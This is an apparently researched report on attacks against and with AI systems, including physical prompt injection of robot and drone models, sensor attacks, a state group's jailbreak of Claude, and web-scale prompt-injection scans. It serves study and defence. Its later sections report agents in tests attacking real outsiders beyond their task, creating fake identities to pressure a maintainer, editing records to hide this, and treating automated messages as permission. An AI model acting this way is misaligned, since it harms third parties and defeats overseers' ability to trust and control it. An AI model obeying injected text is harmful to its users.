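On the images used to design the signs, the best success rates were 72.8% for landing and 81.8% for driving. The paper gives 95.5% as the highest success rate for drone tracking, though the averages in its main results are 92.0% for GPT-4o and 92.5% for InternVL2.5 8B, a smaller open model. The table shows how often each model gave the attacker's answer on new images, with and without the sign.

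| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL2.5, no sign | InternVL2.5, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Drone tracking | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Driving | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Robotic vehicle, sign on the obstacle | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Robotic vehicle, sign beside the route | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

The weaker model, InternVL2.5, was less safe than GPT-4o to begin with and often made the dangerous choice without any attack. In the driving task, the sign raised its error rate by only 18 percentage points, compared with 80 for GPT-4o.

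In the robotic vehicle tests, a second robot blocked the way, so the correct command was to stop. The researchers gave the models photographs from the vehicle's camera and recorded their commands. In one case, GPT-4o wrote that moving forward could cause a collision, but still ordered the vehicle forward because the sign suggested it was safe. The landing attack also worked in a closed loop in a flight simulator, where the drone landed on the hazardous roof in 92% of runs with the sign and always chose the safe roof without it.

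### Tests on newer models

Later tests have included models newer than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. In *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) put printed notes on a table where a robot arm was supposed to sort fruit and vegetables into baskets. They gave photographs of the table to three models and recorded the models' plans, without moving the arm. The notes succeeded in 27.0% of trials on GPT-4o, 29.4% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% on Qwen3-VL-32B. These rates are lower than those in the CHAI study partly because the researchers worded the notes manually and didn't optimise them for each model.

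Notes that resembled ordinary labels never worked. Notes presented as coming from an operator, a system update or a safety rule succeeded between 57% and 80% of the time on GPT-4o and Gemini, depending on how the user had worded the task. When the user explained the task more fully by stating the whole sorting rule, the overall success rate on Gemini rose to 41.2%, apparently because a note could then replace that rule with another.

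Samarakoon and colleagues also separated two reasons why a model might resist. They counted how often each model mentioned the note in its explanation, and how often it followed the notes it mentioned:

| Model | Mentioned the note | Followed it when mentioned | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.1% | 76.7% | 26.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.1% | 56.4% | 29.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 24.2% | 20.7% | 5.0% |

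Qwen did better on both measures. GPT-4o mostly avoided the attack because it left the note out of its reasoning. That protection is fragile, since a larger or better-placed note might attract more attention.

More capable models are not necessarily more resistant to these attacks. *Devil in the Lens* (2026) tested text injection on 12 models for wearable devices and found that larger models were generally more vulnerable. Gemini 3, the newest Gemini version in the test, was among the most vulnerable. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested another set of ten models, digitally and with physical signs. All the models named in these studies are older than the leading models of late 2026, so the results may not apply to the latest robots.

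A sign can also cause trouble by delaying a model's answer without changing it. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) studies text in a scene that makes a model reason for longer than it needs to. At 30 miles per hour, a car travels more than 13 metres during each second of delay.

### Sensor attacks on robot control models

A vision-language-action model turns camera images and a spoken or written request directly into a robot's movements, without a separate planning program. In *Phantom Menace* (AAAI 2026), Lu, Chen and colleagues tried six camera attacks and two microphone attacks on four such models. They simulated the attacks first, then repeated them on a real robot arm that moved blocks. The table shows how many of the real arm's ten attempts at the task succeeded.

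| Attack | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | π0-fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| Laser that blinds the camera | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Projected light | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Coloured stripes from electromagnetic interference | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Blur from ultrasound | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Jammed microphone | 0 | 7 | 0 | 3 |
| Inaudible voice command | 3 | 0 | 9 | 9 |

The ultrasound attack works on cameras that correct for shaking. The sound vibrates the camera's motion sensor, and the stabilising software blurs the picture by correcting for movement that never happened. The voice attack uses ultrasound or a laser to make the microphone register words that people nearby can't hear. In this test, the words were a command to the robot to ignore its instructions and stay still. OpenVLA-OFT, which its designers had built to follow language more closely, failed every time.

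During the attacks, the arm dropped objects, hit its surroundings, picked up the wrong item or moved erratically. But the figures count every failed task, even if the failure was harmless, as it may be when a robot stays still.

Some of the physical results are much worse than the simulated ones, although Lu and colleagues say the two agree well. Under strong projected light, π0 completed 97.8% of one set of simulated tasks but only one attempt in ten on the real arm. The comparison is imperfect because the tasks and training data differed, but a company that tested only in simulation could badly overestimate how well its robot resists such attacks.

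### A robot taken over through Bluetooth

An attacker may be able to compromise a robot without fooling its sensors or its model. In September 2025 the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed flaws in the Bluetooth feature that owners use to connect robots from the Chinese company Unitree to Wi-Fi. The affected robots included the four-legged Go2 and B2 and the humanoid G1 and H1.

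The robots all used the same built-in encryption keys, so anyone who extracted the keys from one robot could send messages that the others accepted. The software also didn't check the network details it received, so an attacker could insert commands in them and run those commands with full control of the robot's computer. A compromised robot could then search for others within Bluetooth range and infect them. Unitree said later that month that it had completed most of the fixes.

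This demonstration exploited ordinary software flaws. Separate keys for each robot and proper checks on incoming data would have prevented it, but better image recognition would not have. The attack also gives an intruder more options than one using a sign or sticker, because the intruder can spy on people through the cameras and microphones as well as control the robot's movements.

### Comparing sensors

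One defence against false measurements is to compare readings from several kinds of sensor. *What Would Trojans Do?* (2023) found that attacks on cameras alone had limited effect on cars with several sensors, and proposed a monitor that raises an alarm when the sensors disagree. *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) found that combining a camera with LiDAR filtered out crude LiDAR attacks. The software can reject false laser points that suggest a car where the camera shows empty road.

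A more careful attacker can make the sensors appear to agree. Autonomous Vehicle International describes research at Duke University in which a few false points just in front of or behind a real object confused the combined system. The camera also detects a car in that direction, but a single camera measures distance poorly, so its data may not conflict with the false points. Comparing sensors also doesn't help against a printed instruction, because the sign is really there.

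### Checks over time

Another defence looks for changes that make no physical sense, such as a pedestrian who suddenly shrinks. Xie and colleagues tested their umbrella against three such checks. PercepGuard detected 60.7% of the original attacks but only 2.8% after the team redesigned the pattern to change the box more plausibly. VOGUES detected 52.4% of the redesigned attacks but also flagged 66.3% of ordinary umbrellas. VisionGuard missed the attack at every setting the team tried in simulation.

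Road-sign memory involves a similar trade-off. Requiring a car to detect a sign more than once before storing it makes fake signs harder to plant but real ones easier to hide, unless the manufacturer also improves the detector. Suppose a car has four chances to detect a sign and must detect it twice. In the earlier example, this would cut the faking attack's success rate from 34% to about 5%, but raise the hiding attack's from 66% to about 95%.

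### Better models and limits on text

Lu and colleagues used adversarial training to make their robot models more resistant, which lowered ordinary performance by about 3%. The benefit varied greatly between attacks. In one set of simulated tasks, OpenVLA's success rate under medium ultrasound blur rose from 0% to 66.6%, but under interference that cut off part of the image it rose only from 0.6% to 3.4%. The training used the same six kinds of camera attack as the test, so the results don't show how well the training would work against a new kind.

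The Florida team tried to fix the cause of the stereo error instead of adding more examples to the training data. It changed conventional algorithms to recognise repeated patterns and avoid false matches, and modified the AI models to respond differently to such patterns.

Samarakoon and colleagues tested three defences against printed instructions. Covering all text in the image before the model received it stopped every attack. Asking the same model to check the plan in a separate call cut successful attacks by 85% on GPT-4o and 90% on Gemini. Telling the model to ignore text in the scene cut them by 75.3% on GPT-4o and 98.9% on Gemini. The researchers used the same printed notes throughout and did not try to adapt them to get round the defences.

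Covering the text in a robot's images is suitable if the robot sorts fruit, but not if it has to read medicine labels. A self-driving car may also need to follow a handwritten sign held by a road worker. Burbano and colleagues conclude that a robot has to judge whether an instruction is appropriate to its situation and task, which is much harder than detecting text in an image.

### Stopping safely

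Engineers can also limit the harm by adding a simple controller, separate from the AI model, that overrides dangerous commands. In the CHAI test with the robotic vehicle, a distance sensor connected directly to the brakes could have stopped the vehicle from driving into the obstacle, regardless of the sign. But the controller needs its own reliable measurements, which a sensor can't provide if an attacker has taped over or blinded it.

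An attacker may also want the machine to stop. The checkerboard pattern could make a car brake in front of other traffic, and the inaudible voice command kept a robot arm from doing its job. The safest response therefore depends on the machine. A car may need to slow down gradually and pull over, while a robot arm may need to stop moving but keep its gripper closed so it doesn't drop what it is holding. A drone would fall if it switched off its motors in the air. It can hover until its battery runs low, but then it has to choose somewhere to land. If a vision-language model makes that choice, a printed sign can influence it.

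## Cases that fit neither category neatly

Some incidents are both attacks on AI and attacks with AI, and others are neither. Three questions help place an incident in the two-by-two table: did somebody deliberately turn an AI system from its proper purpose, did that change cause the harm, and who was harmed? People can still dispute the answers, mostly because operators, users and bystanders want different things from the same system.

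### Jailbreaks and the 2025 espionage campaign

In November 2025 Anthropic announced that it had disrupted a spying operation that relied on its AI, Claude. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* calls the group behind it GTG-1002. The law firm Paul, Weiss's *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large Scale AI Orchestrated Cyberattack* describes it as a Chinese state-sponsored group that got past Claude's safety rules by presenting the work as defensive testing by a cybersecurity firm. Claude then carried out 80 to 90% of the operation independently. The group tried to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

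According to Sophos, the group connected Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to ordinary open-source security testing tools. Claude scanned internet-facing services, exploited a flaw in a public web server, collected login keys and access tokens, and used them to move through the victim's cloud systems. People set the overall direction, while Claude decided what to probe next.

There is a good case for calling this simply an attack with AI. The spies were Claude's users, and Claude did what they asked. The target organisations were at risk whether or not they used Claude, and fixing the web server would have helped them, while securing their own AI tools would not. Schröer and colleagues also mention several models without safety rules that are sold to criminals on the dark web, such as WormGPT. The victims would have noticed no difference if the spies had used one of those instead.

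But Anthropic, which runs Claude, had tried to prevent such work, and the spies had to lie to Claude to get it done. Compromise includes making a system act against the purposes of those who run it, so the lie was an attack on an AI system, even though the harm fell on the organisations that the spies then used Claude to break into. The campaign belongs in the table's bottom-left cell, as an attack both on AI and with it. A count of companies whose own assistants were turned against them should still exclude these organisations.

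LameHug, malware from 2025, is closer to a pure attack with AI. According to Sophos, it used a publicly hosted language model to generate commands for exploring Windows computers and stealing data from Ukrainian government targets. A request for a command that lists files looks innocent by itself, so the attackers may not have needed a jailbreak.

People often confuse jailbreaks with prompt injection. Schröer and colleagues call a prompt a jailbreak if it breaks an explicit safety rule, which a prompt injection need not do. In their email example, a request to summarise earlier messages is a jailbreak only if the developer has forbidden the assistant to disclose them and the prompt tells the assistant to forget its rules. By that definition, a stranger's email that overrode such a rule would be a jailbreak, even though the victim would be the assistant's user.

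For a study of harm, the more important difference is that a jailbreak gives the user what they want, while an indirect prompt injection usually harms the user.

### One AI against another

Schröer and colleagues describe MalGAN, a program that generates malicious files designed to evade malware detectors. Other researchers have used language models to discover jailbreaks automatically. These are attacks on AI, even though AI also increases what the attacker can produce, as it does in AI-written phishing. If a detector misses a malicious file, the victim suffers the same loss and the detector needs the same repair whether a person or a program designed the file. The attacker's use of AI is a separate fact worth recording. It doesn't show that anyone meant harm, because a defender can also use MalGAN's files to train a detector.

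An attack is harder to classify when the attacker hijacks an agent and uses it against outsiders. Suppose an accountant's agent reads an email whose hidden text makes it send a false invoice to all 200 clients. To a client, this is an ordinary fraudulent email, so from that perspective it makes some sense for Sophos to file hijacked AI workflows under malicious use.

The accountant's part in the case matters more for classification. Without the hidden text, the agent would have sent nothing. The invoices were also more convincing than a stranger's email because they came from an address the clients knew, and the accountant could stop further ones by disconnecting the agent. The case is an attack on AI that harms third parties, and from the first invoice onwards it is also a fraud committed with AI. Similarly, security staff have long treated an infected home computer that sends spam as both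 a victim and a source.

If the invoices contain the hidden text too, the clients' own agents may obey it and write to their contacts. The average number of new agents that each hijacked agent compromises is

R = n × p

where n is the number of contacts it writes to and p is the share of them whose agents obey. With 200 contacts and a share of 1%, R is 2, so the number of newly hijacked agents doubles in each round until the attack runs out of new contacts. If R is below 1, the attack dies out. Sophos lists attacks by one agent on another among the patterns it expects to add to its scheme.

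### Harm done by an AI that nobody compromised

Suppose an agent submits malicious code to a stranger's software project. The person who receives the code may be unable to tell which of these explanations is true:

| Why the agent submits the code | Attack on AI | Attack with AI |
|---|---|---|
| A criminal asks a model without safety rules to do it | No | Yes |
| A criminal jailbreaks a model to get it done | Yes | Yes |
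| A criminal's hidden text hijacks someone else's agent | Yes | Yes |
| The agent does it unprompted, to finish a task it was given | No | No |

The last of these happened in July 2026, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which agents had to solve a security challenge in a simulated network. AISI had left the agents' internet access on and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks to measure what the models could do. In 10 runs, an agent took action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the Mythos 5 actions occurred in nine of that model's 43 runs.

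In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it. When someone publicly challenged the code, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

The incident belongs in Hayward and Maas's third category, crimes by AI, because nobody had hijacked or jailbroken the agent or asked it to attack outsiders. "Crime" may be too strong a word, though. Campedelli distinguishes deviant, unlawful and criminal behaviour by machines, and counts breaches of contract as unlawful. GitHub confirmed that some of the agent's actions broke its terms of service, which would make them unlawful in this sense, whether or not they were also criminal.

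One could argue that AISI itself compromised the model, since it removed the filters and, in some runs, a faulty prompt made the challenge seem impossible to solve within the rules. But AISI had permission to remove the filters and did not intend the result, and agents behaved the same way in some runs with correct instructions.

The incident might also have been a mistake, since Mythos 5 described the people it targeted as simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested this explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (2026). They took a summary of the agent's work from just before it submitted the code, added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, and let the model continue in a simulation. With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would be out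 of scope and harm a real person. But even with all 16, it attacked in every run. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Missing information therefore does not seem to explain the attack, although a model that recognises a simulation may behave differently in one. The problem also extended beyond Mythos 5. Six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that doing so would harm real people. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) found similar behaviour in a newer OpenAI model, again in simulation. The model often asked for permission and then treated an automated message as approval. An attacker who could forge such a message might exploit this weakness to attack the AI system.

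Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to systems belonging to real companies or other outsiders. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the open internet. GTG-1002, the group behind the espionage campaign, had also given Claude a false story about a test, but it lied deliberately to cause a break-in, whereas the testers made a mistake. Nobody could detect this difference in intent by examining the model alone.

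In the AISI test, the agent also tried to plant instructions where other people's coding assistants might read and follow them. If one had done so, its user would have been the victim of an ordinary prompt injection, except that the attacker was an AI that nobody had compromised.

One agent also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found the accounts and used them. This resembles prompt injection because an agent acted on a stranger's text, but the messages offered help with the agents' existing task rather than replacing it. AISI calls this "collaboration", which describes it better than "compromise". The case for calling it an injection would be stronger if such a message led an agent to attack outsiders when it would otherwise have stayed within the rules.

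These examples come from tests, but Anthropic also cites one from ordinary use. An autonomous OpenClaw agent submitted code to matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. When a maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a personal attack on the maintainer to try to force them to accept it. If the agent's owner had ordered the article, this would instead be a case of a person using AI to attack someone.

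### Fake installers and stolen computing power

Criminals use advertisements and manipulated search results to promote fake installers for AI products, and Sophos counts these installers as malicious targeting of AI. The category covers attacks that succeed because of how AI systems are "built and adopted", and this fraud does depend on the rush to adopt them. Grouping it with other AI threats may also help a company warn staff who want to try new tools.

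A fake installer for an AI product belongs in the right-hand column because it uses the product only as bait. A website selling fake tickets to a cup final uses the match in the same way.

In a variant, an attacker gets a real chatbot to produce harmful installation instructions, then shares the conversation with people looking for an AI tool. The page may look trustworthy because it is on the chatbot company's own site. The attacker uses the chatbot both to write the instructions and to lure victims, but has not turned it against its own user. Unless the attacker needed a jailbreak, this too is an attack with AI.

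Theft of computing power compromises an AI system but can harm only its owner. Suppose a thief copies the secret key that a clinic uses to pay for a language model, and sends the model 50,000 questions. The model answers them normally and the clinic gets the bill. This is much like using a stolen phone card, and the weakness lies in how the clinic stored its key. It is still a compromise of the AI system, because the system includes its permissions and the thief has used them at the clinic's expense. The attack harms others only if the thief goes further, for example by using up the clinic's allowance so that its doctors can't get answers.

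An attacker who secretly mines cryptocurrency on the server running a clinic's AI model has not compromised the AI system if the model works as before. If the mining slows the model so much that doctors can't use it, the attacker has compromised the system's availability.

An attacker may also bring an AI onto the victim's computer. *FALC* (Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues, 2026), a guide for investigators to the traces that AI systems leave, includes AI that someone runs on a computer without its owner's consent, perhaps as part of malware. The attacker has then compromised the computer and uses the AI as a tool. Sophos regards malware with a built-in language model as theoretical so far. One ready-made file containing both a model and the software to run it is just under 4 gigabytes, which is conspicuously large for malware.

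Staeves and colleagues note that unusual billing records can be an early sign of misuse. When a model runs on someone else's servers, these records may be the only evidence an investigator can get.

### Attacks with a defensible aim

Some artists use data poisoning, altering the pictures they publish so that a model trained on them learns something false. With enough altered pictures of dogs, the model might draw a cat when someone asks for a dog. The artists can say that they changed only their own work, and that a company could have avoided the damage by asking permission. But they can't choose who is harmed, and it may be a customer who took nothing from them, or a blind person using a program trained on the same images to describe photographs. Whether the poisoning is justified depends partly on whether the company had any right to the pictures.

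Comiter similarly compares attacks that help people evade a repressive government's AI surveillance with Tor and VPNs, services that help people hide their internet activity. The purposes are similar, but the methods are less so. Tor conceals its user without making surveillance equipment report anything false, whereas patterned glasses may make a face-recognition system identify the wearer as another person. The police may then look for that person, so an attack with a good aim can harm someone innocent.

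Comiter is not entirely consistent on whether an attack must be malicious. In his executive summary, he describes adversaries who serve "a malicious end goal", but his formal definition doesn't require malice.

"Compromise" is more useful as a neutral description than as a moral judgment, provided nobody treats a count of compromises as a count of wrongs. An engineer who finds that a camera has misidentified someone needs to work out how it happened, often before anyone knows who did it or why. The moral reading still has some merit, because words like "attack" and "adversary" already imply condemnation, and a government could use them to present dissidents as a security threat.

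Security testers are an easier case because their work serves the operator's purposes. They may make a system reveal a secret or break a rule, but they do it with the operator's consent and so that the operator can fix the flaw.

### Whether the distinction is collapsing

The distinction between the two categories may seem to matter less as agents do more of the work for both attackers and ordinary users. GTG-1002 compromised an agent and then attacked with it. The accountant's agent was attacked and then used in an attack within minutes, and the agent in the AISI test targeted people and their AI assistants in the same effort. An analyst who must give each incident a single label will often have to leave out part of what happened.

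Existing catalogues of attacks are also poorly suited to mixed cases. Sophos notes that MITRE's ATLAS, which listed 84 techniques in November 2025, concentrates on attacks on AI. MITRE's older catalogue of cyberattacks, ATT&CK, covers the individual steps of an operation like GTG-1002's, which used about 30 ATT&CK techniques. The software that let Claude coordinate these techniques set the operation apart, but as of June 2026 ATT&CK had no entry for such coordination.

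Labeling the two steps separately, instead of calling the whole incident an "AI attack", helps show that different people have to prevent them. In the accountant's case, the developer can make the agent less likely to obey hidden text, and the accountant can require approval before it sends invoices. A client can do neither, but can phone the accountant before paying into a new bank account.

The two kinds of attack also require different investigations. When AI was the tool, Staeves and colleagues say, investigators mainly need to determine what the user did and intended, which they can do from chat histories and log files with established methods. When AI was the target, they must also find out what caused the system to act, because only that links the action to a person. This can be much harder. A poisoned training set may be too large to check manually, automated searches for anomalies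 are still too unreliable, and investigators have no established way to work out how particular data changed a model.

The AISI test fits neither category, but its steps have separate remedies. AISI is adding tighter network controls and live monitoring to restrain its own test agents. The maintainer stopped the malicious code by reviewing it, and a member of the public who suspected the code opened it in an isolated environment. Neither precaution would necessarily protect a coding assistant that read the planted instructions. Such an assistant needs the same defences against prompt injection whether a criminal or another AI wrote the instructions.

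## How often these attacks happen outside the laboratory

Nobody knows how often attackers compromise AI systems, partly because people use the word "attack" for anything from a laboratory experiment to a theft. The evidence comes in four grades.

| Grade | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory demonstration | The attack can work on a test system | Whether it works on a product people use |
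| Flaw shown in a deployed product | The attack works on such a product | Whether anyone except researchers has tried it |
| Attempt found in the field | Somebody has tried it on strangers | Whether it worked |
| Harm to an identified victim | A particular person or organisation lost something | How many others did |

The Hacker News' *AI "Mind Viruses" Can Spread Between Agents Through Persistent Prompt Files* (2026) reports a laboratory experiment in which Anthropic and the Swiss university EPFL showed that harmful instructions could spread from agent to agent. A one-paragraph warning cut the spread to nearly zero. The Hacker News' *Amazon Kiro Prompt Injection Can Exfiltrate Sensitive Data Through Kiro Powers* (2026) describes a flaw in a deployed product, Amazon's coding tool Kiro, that could expose sensitive data when a user opened a malicious project and sent the agent a message. Mascellino's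 *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (2026) reports attempted attacks outside the laboratory. The security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency payments.

Identified victims are much harder to find. The Cline incident comes close, but Cline found no evidence that it had exposed user data.

### Totals that mix different things

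An accurate total can still mislead if it mixes attacks on real victims with researchers' exercises. Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, cite a study of 89 "real-world" attack scenarios drawn from the AI Incident Database and MITRE's ATLAS. But ATLAS includes such exercises, among them the evasion of Kaspersky's malware detector, so the study's total is not a count of victims.

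A count of attacks on AI systems is a poor guide to defence if it also includes attacks carried out with AI. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) describes a criminal who used a team of agents to steal other people's login details. Protecting a company's own AI assistant would do little to stop such theft.

### Two scans of the web

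The broadest evidence of attempts comes from two scans of Common Crawl, a public archive that copies billions of web pages each month. Counting every page that contains a typical injection phrase would overstate the number of attempts, because many of those pages are articles about prompt injection. Unit 42's report on the subject opens with a request that AI agents not follow the examples in it.

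For its scan published in April 2026, Google searched for common injection phrases, used its Gemini model to judge whether each one was out of place on its page, and had people check the results. Most of the injections were pranks, advice to AI summarisers, or attempts to promote a business or keep AI agents away. One site tried to lure agents to a page that never finished loading. A few injections aimed to steal data or delete files, but these were mostly crude experiments or pranks by individual site owners. Google found little use of the more advanced theft methods that researchers had published in 2025.

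Google repeated the scan on several versions of the archive and found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. It gave no absolute numbers, so the rise could have been from 25 to 33 or from 25,000 to 33,000.

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) give counts for a slightly earlier month in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched about half of the October 2025 archive, or 1.2 billion addresses, for 3,963 phrases and found 27,860 matches. After grouping similar matches and checking them partly by hand, they confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000.

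The team found another 3,312 injections through Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers, which brought the total to 15,387. These extra cases don't help estimate how common injections are, because the team searched specifically for them. The table shows what the injections were meant to do. Some had more than one purpose, so the numbers add up to more than the total.

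| Aim | Injections | Hosts (roughly, websites) |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Find out whether a visitor is an AI | 3,096 | 245 |
| Replace the AI's task, for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, person or source | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

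Of the 13 attempts at theft, four were requests for secrets and nine were requests for the AI system to reveal its own instructions. Intruders seem to have written few of the injections, since site operators put 80.6% of those in the archive into their own sites. Visitors' comments accounted for 1.8%.

Much of the total also came from a few sources. Only 54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections, and one website contained 1,262 copies of an instruction to send users to a different site. A single site owner could therefore change the count noticeably, which is another reason to be cautious about Google's 32%. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, Forcepoint's researchers believe that templates shared between sites suggest organised tools. Khodayari and colleagues found no evidence of coordination, and site owners may have copied the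 wording from one another.

### Whether models obeyed

Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether AI models would follow these injections. They chose 100 different injections and asked 13 models to summarize the pages containing them, giving each page in four formats. The models followed the injections in 81 of the 5,200 runs, or 1.6%.

Small models followed the injected instructions most often, in 8% of runs when they received a page as plain text. This format removes the code that would have shown that the injection was hidden from human readers. Closed models, such as OpenAI's GPT models, followed the instructions in 0.6% of runs across all formats. Some of the low rates are less reassuring because about a quarter of runs ended in an error when the models received the complete response from the website's server, which was too long for some of them. In six runs, a model pointed out the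 injection but still followed it.

Together, the two parts of the study suggest that a system summarising random web pages would encounter an injection about once in 124,000 pages and obey one about once in 8 million. These estimates are rough because the test gave rare injections the same weight as common ones, and people don't browse at random.

Most of the 15,387 injections on the web were only instructions to produce something like a list of random numbers, so it would be seriously misleading to multiply that total by a success rate from a different experiment. Using the 87.5% that Zhang and colleagues measured for their false-memory emails, for example, would give more than 13,000 successful attacks.

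The study probably underestimates both the number of injections and the harm they could do. It searched for known phrases, so it could have missed disguised wording, other languages and text inside images. Such a search also finds careless attackers more easily than skilled ones, which may partly explain why the attacks both teams found looked crude. Neither scan covered private email or most social media. The models in the test could only write summaries, while an agent with access to a bank account could do far more damage by obeying a single injected sentence.

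### Attempts to steal, and tools for sale

Besides the scam page for military glasses, Unit 42 describes a dozen cases from its monitoring of the internet. One hidden comment contained instructions for agents to send $5,000 to a PayPal account. Other pages were designed to make agents donate money, buy running shoes or sign up for a paid plan, and one contained instructions to print the word "cabbage" five million times.

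Unit 42 rates each case by the attacker's intent, so an instruction to delete a database is "critical" even if no agent that reads the page has a database to delete. Of the injections it detected, 14.2% were meant to destroy data. In the 1.2-billion-address study, only about 1% contained commands of that kind. The two teams looked at different pages and used different categories, so neither figure can be generalized to the whole web. Unit 42 says that attackers are now using prompt injection as a weapon. Its cases show attempts, but it does not report that any of them succeeded.

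State-aligned groups are also experimenting with these attacks. The Hacker News' *Russia-Aligned UAC-0099 Plants Nuclear Weapon Prompt in Malware to Disrupt AI Analysis* (2026) describes a malicious script containing a prompt injection aimed at the AI tools defenders use to analyse code.

Criminals have also begun to sell injection tools. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* describes advertisements on closed forums for programs that generate emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages containing injections, with subscriptions from about $150 a month. The calendar invitation looks like a meeting agenda and can appear in the victim's calendar before the victim accepts it. It contains instructions for the assistant to upload data and then delete the instructions. A sample PDF contained an instruction to send all Excel files to an outside address, and virus scanners did not flag it. Proofpoint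 is not sure that an agent would process the instruction, because of where it was in the file.

These advertisements show that sellers expect buyers, but they don't show that anyone has used the tools to rob a victim. Underhill (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, notes that several of the techniques were still experimental when Proofpoint reported them in July 2026, and that Proofpoint had not established that criminals were using them widely.

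### The Alibaba Cloud case

In December 2026 the Chinese company Alibaba Cloud admitted sending instructions of this kind to a customer's AI agent. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), a developer had been using the company's official command-line tool for about an hour when many requests began to fail. Some returned a long block of English text instead of the usual answer. The text contained instructions for the agent to provide information that the developer's requests did not require: the computer's login name and internet address, the developer's email address, the location of the project's code, and the agent's own task, instructions and tools.

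The developer sent nothing back and tried to find out where the text came from. A separate program that checked the server's identity received the same text, but only when its request included the exact label the official tool uses to identify itself. This suggested that the text came from Alibaba's servers rather than a tampered copy of the tool, although another user could not reproduce the result.

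On 2 December the company said a high rate of requests had triggered the text as a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse. It said it would use the details only for security and would no longer send countermeasures as prompts. Its explanation does not explain why the developer could get the text with a single request.

This attempt took place outside the laboratory and is unusually well documented because Alibaba confirmed it. There is no sign that any agent handed over the data. Alibaba's stated aim was defensive, like that of many site owners in the web study. But an agent that obeyed would have revealed private details without its user's permission, which is a compromise whatever Alibaba's motive. Neither web scan could have found this case, because the servers sent the text only in response to requests from one tool.

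### What incident databases record and miss

According to Krawczyk and colleagues, the AI Incident Database contained 5,499 reports of 1,366 incidents in March 2026. Counting reports as incidents would give a total about four times too high, and would partly measure press coverage. The database also includes accidents and near misses. Every entry should name the AI system, the organisation that deployed it and the people harmed or nearly harmed. The fields for the attacker's intent and the cause of failure are optional, and contributors mostly leave them empty, so researchers can't reliably find the attacks by searching.

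A smaller database, AVID, listed 40 vulnerabilities and 10 reports. One of the reports describes a bias with no attacker, in which a model judged the same neutral sentence about a film differently depending on which country the sentence named. ATLAS focuses on attackers, but it organises their methods to help defenders and does not measure how often attackers use those methods.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University defines AI harm more strictly. Its definition requires someone who suffered harm, a harmful event, an AI system, and a direct link between the system's behaviour and the event. A database based on this definition would exclude laboratory demonstrations and failed attempts. It would also need to require that someone caused the behaviour deliberately in order to exclude accidents.

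No definition helps with attacks that never reach a database. The number of publicly known cases is

K = N × d × a × r

where N is the number of successful attacks, d is the share that victims notice, a is the share of those that they correctly trace to a compromised AI system, and r is the share of those that somebody makes public. Suppose, purely for illustration, that these shares are 10%, 50% and 20%. Then only 1% of successful attacks become known. If each attack has an independent 1% chance of becoming known, the chance that 300 of them all stay hidden is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A complete absence of known cases would therefore be fairly strong evidence against thousands of successful attacks, but would not rule out a hundred.

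All three shares could well be low. An attacker can instruct the assistant not to mention the injection, as in EchoLeak, and logs may not show that anyone hijacked it. Reporting to these databases is voluntary, and a company may prefer to fix the problem privately.

Published research is biased toward successful attacks, because a team that breaks into a product has a more interesting result to report than one that fails. One exception is the test in which most road-sign stickers failed to fool commercial cars. Field evidence on data poisoning is even weaker, because outsiders can rarely tell whether planted text has changed a model.

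### Why there is so little known harm

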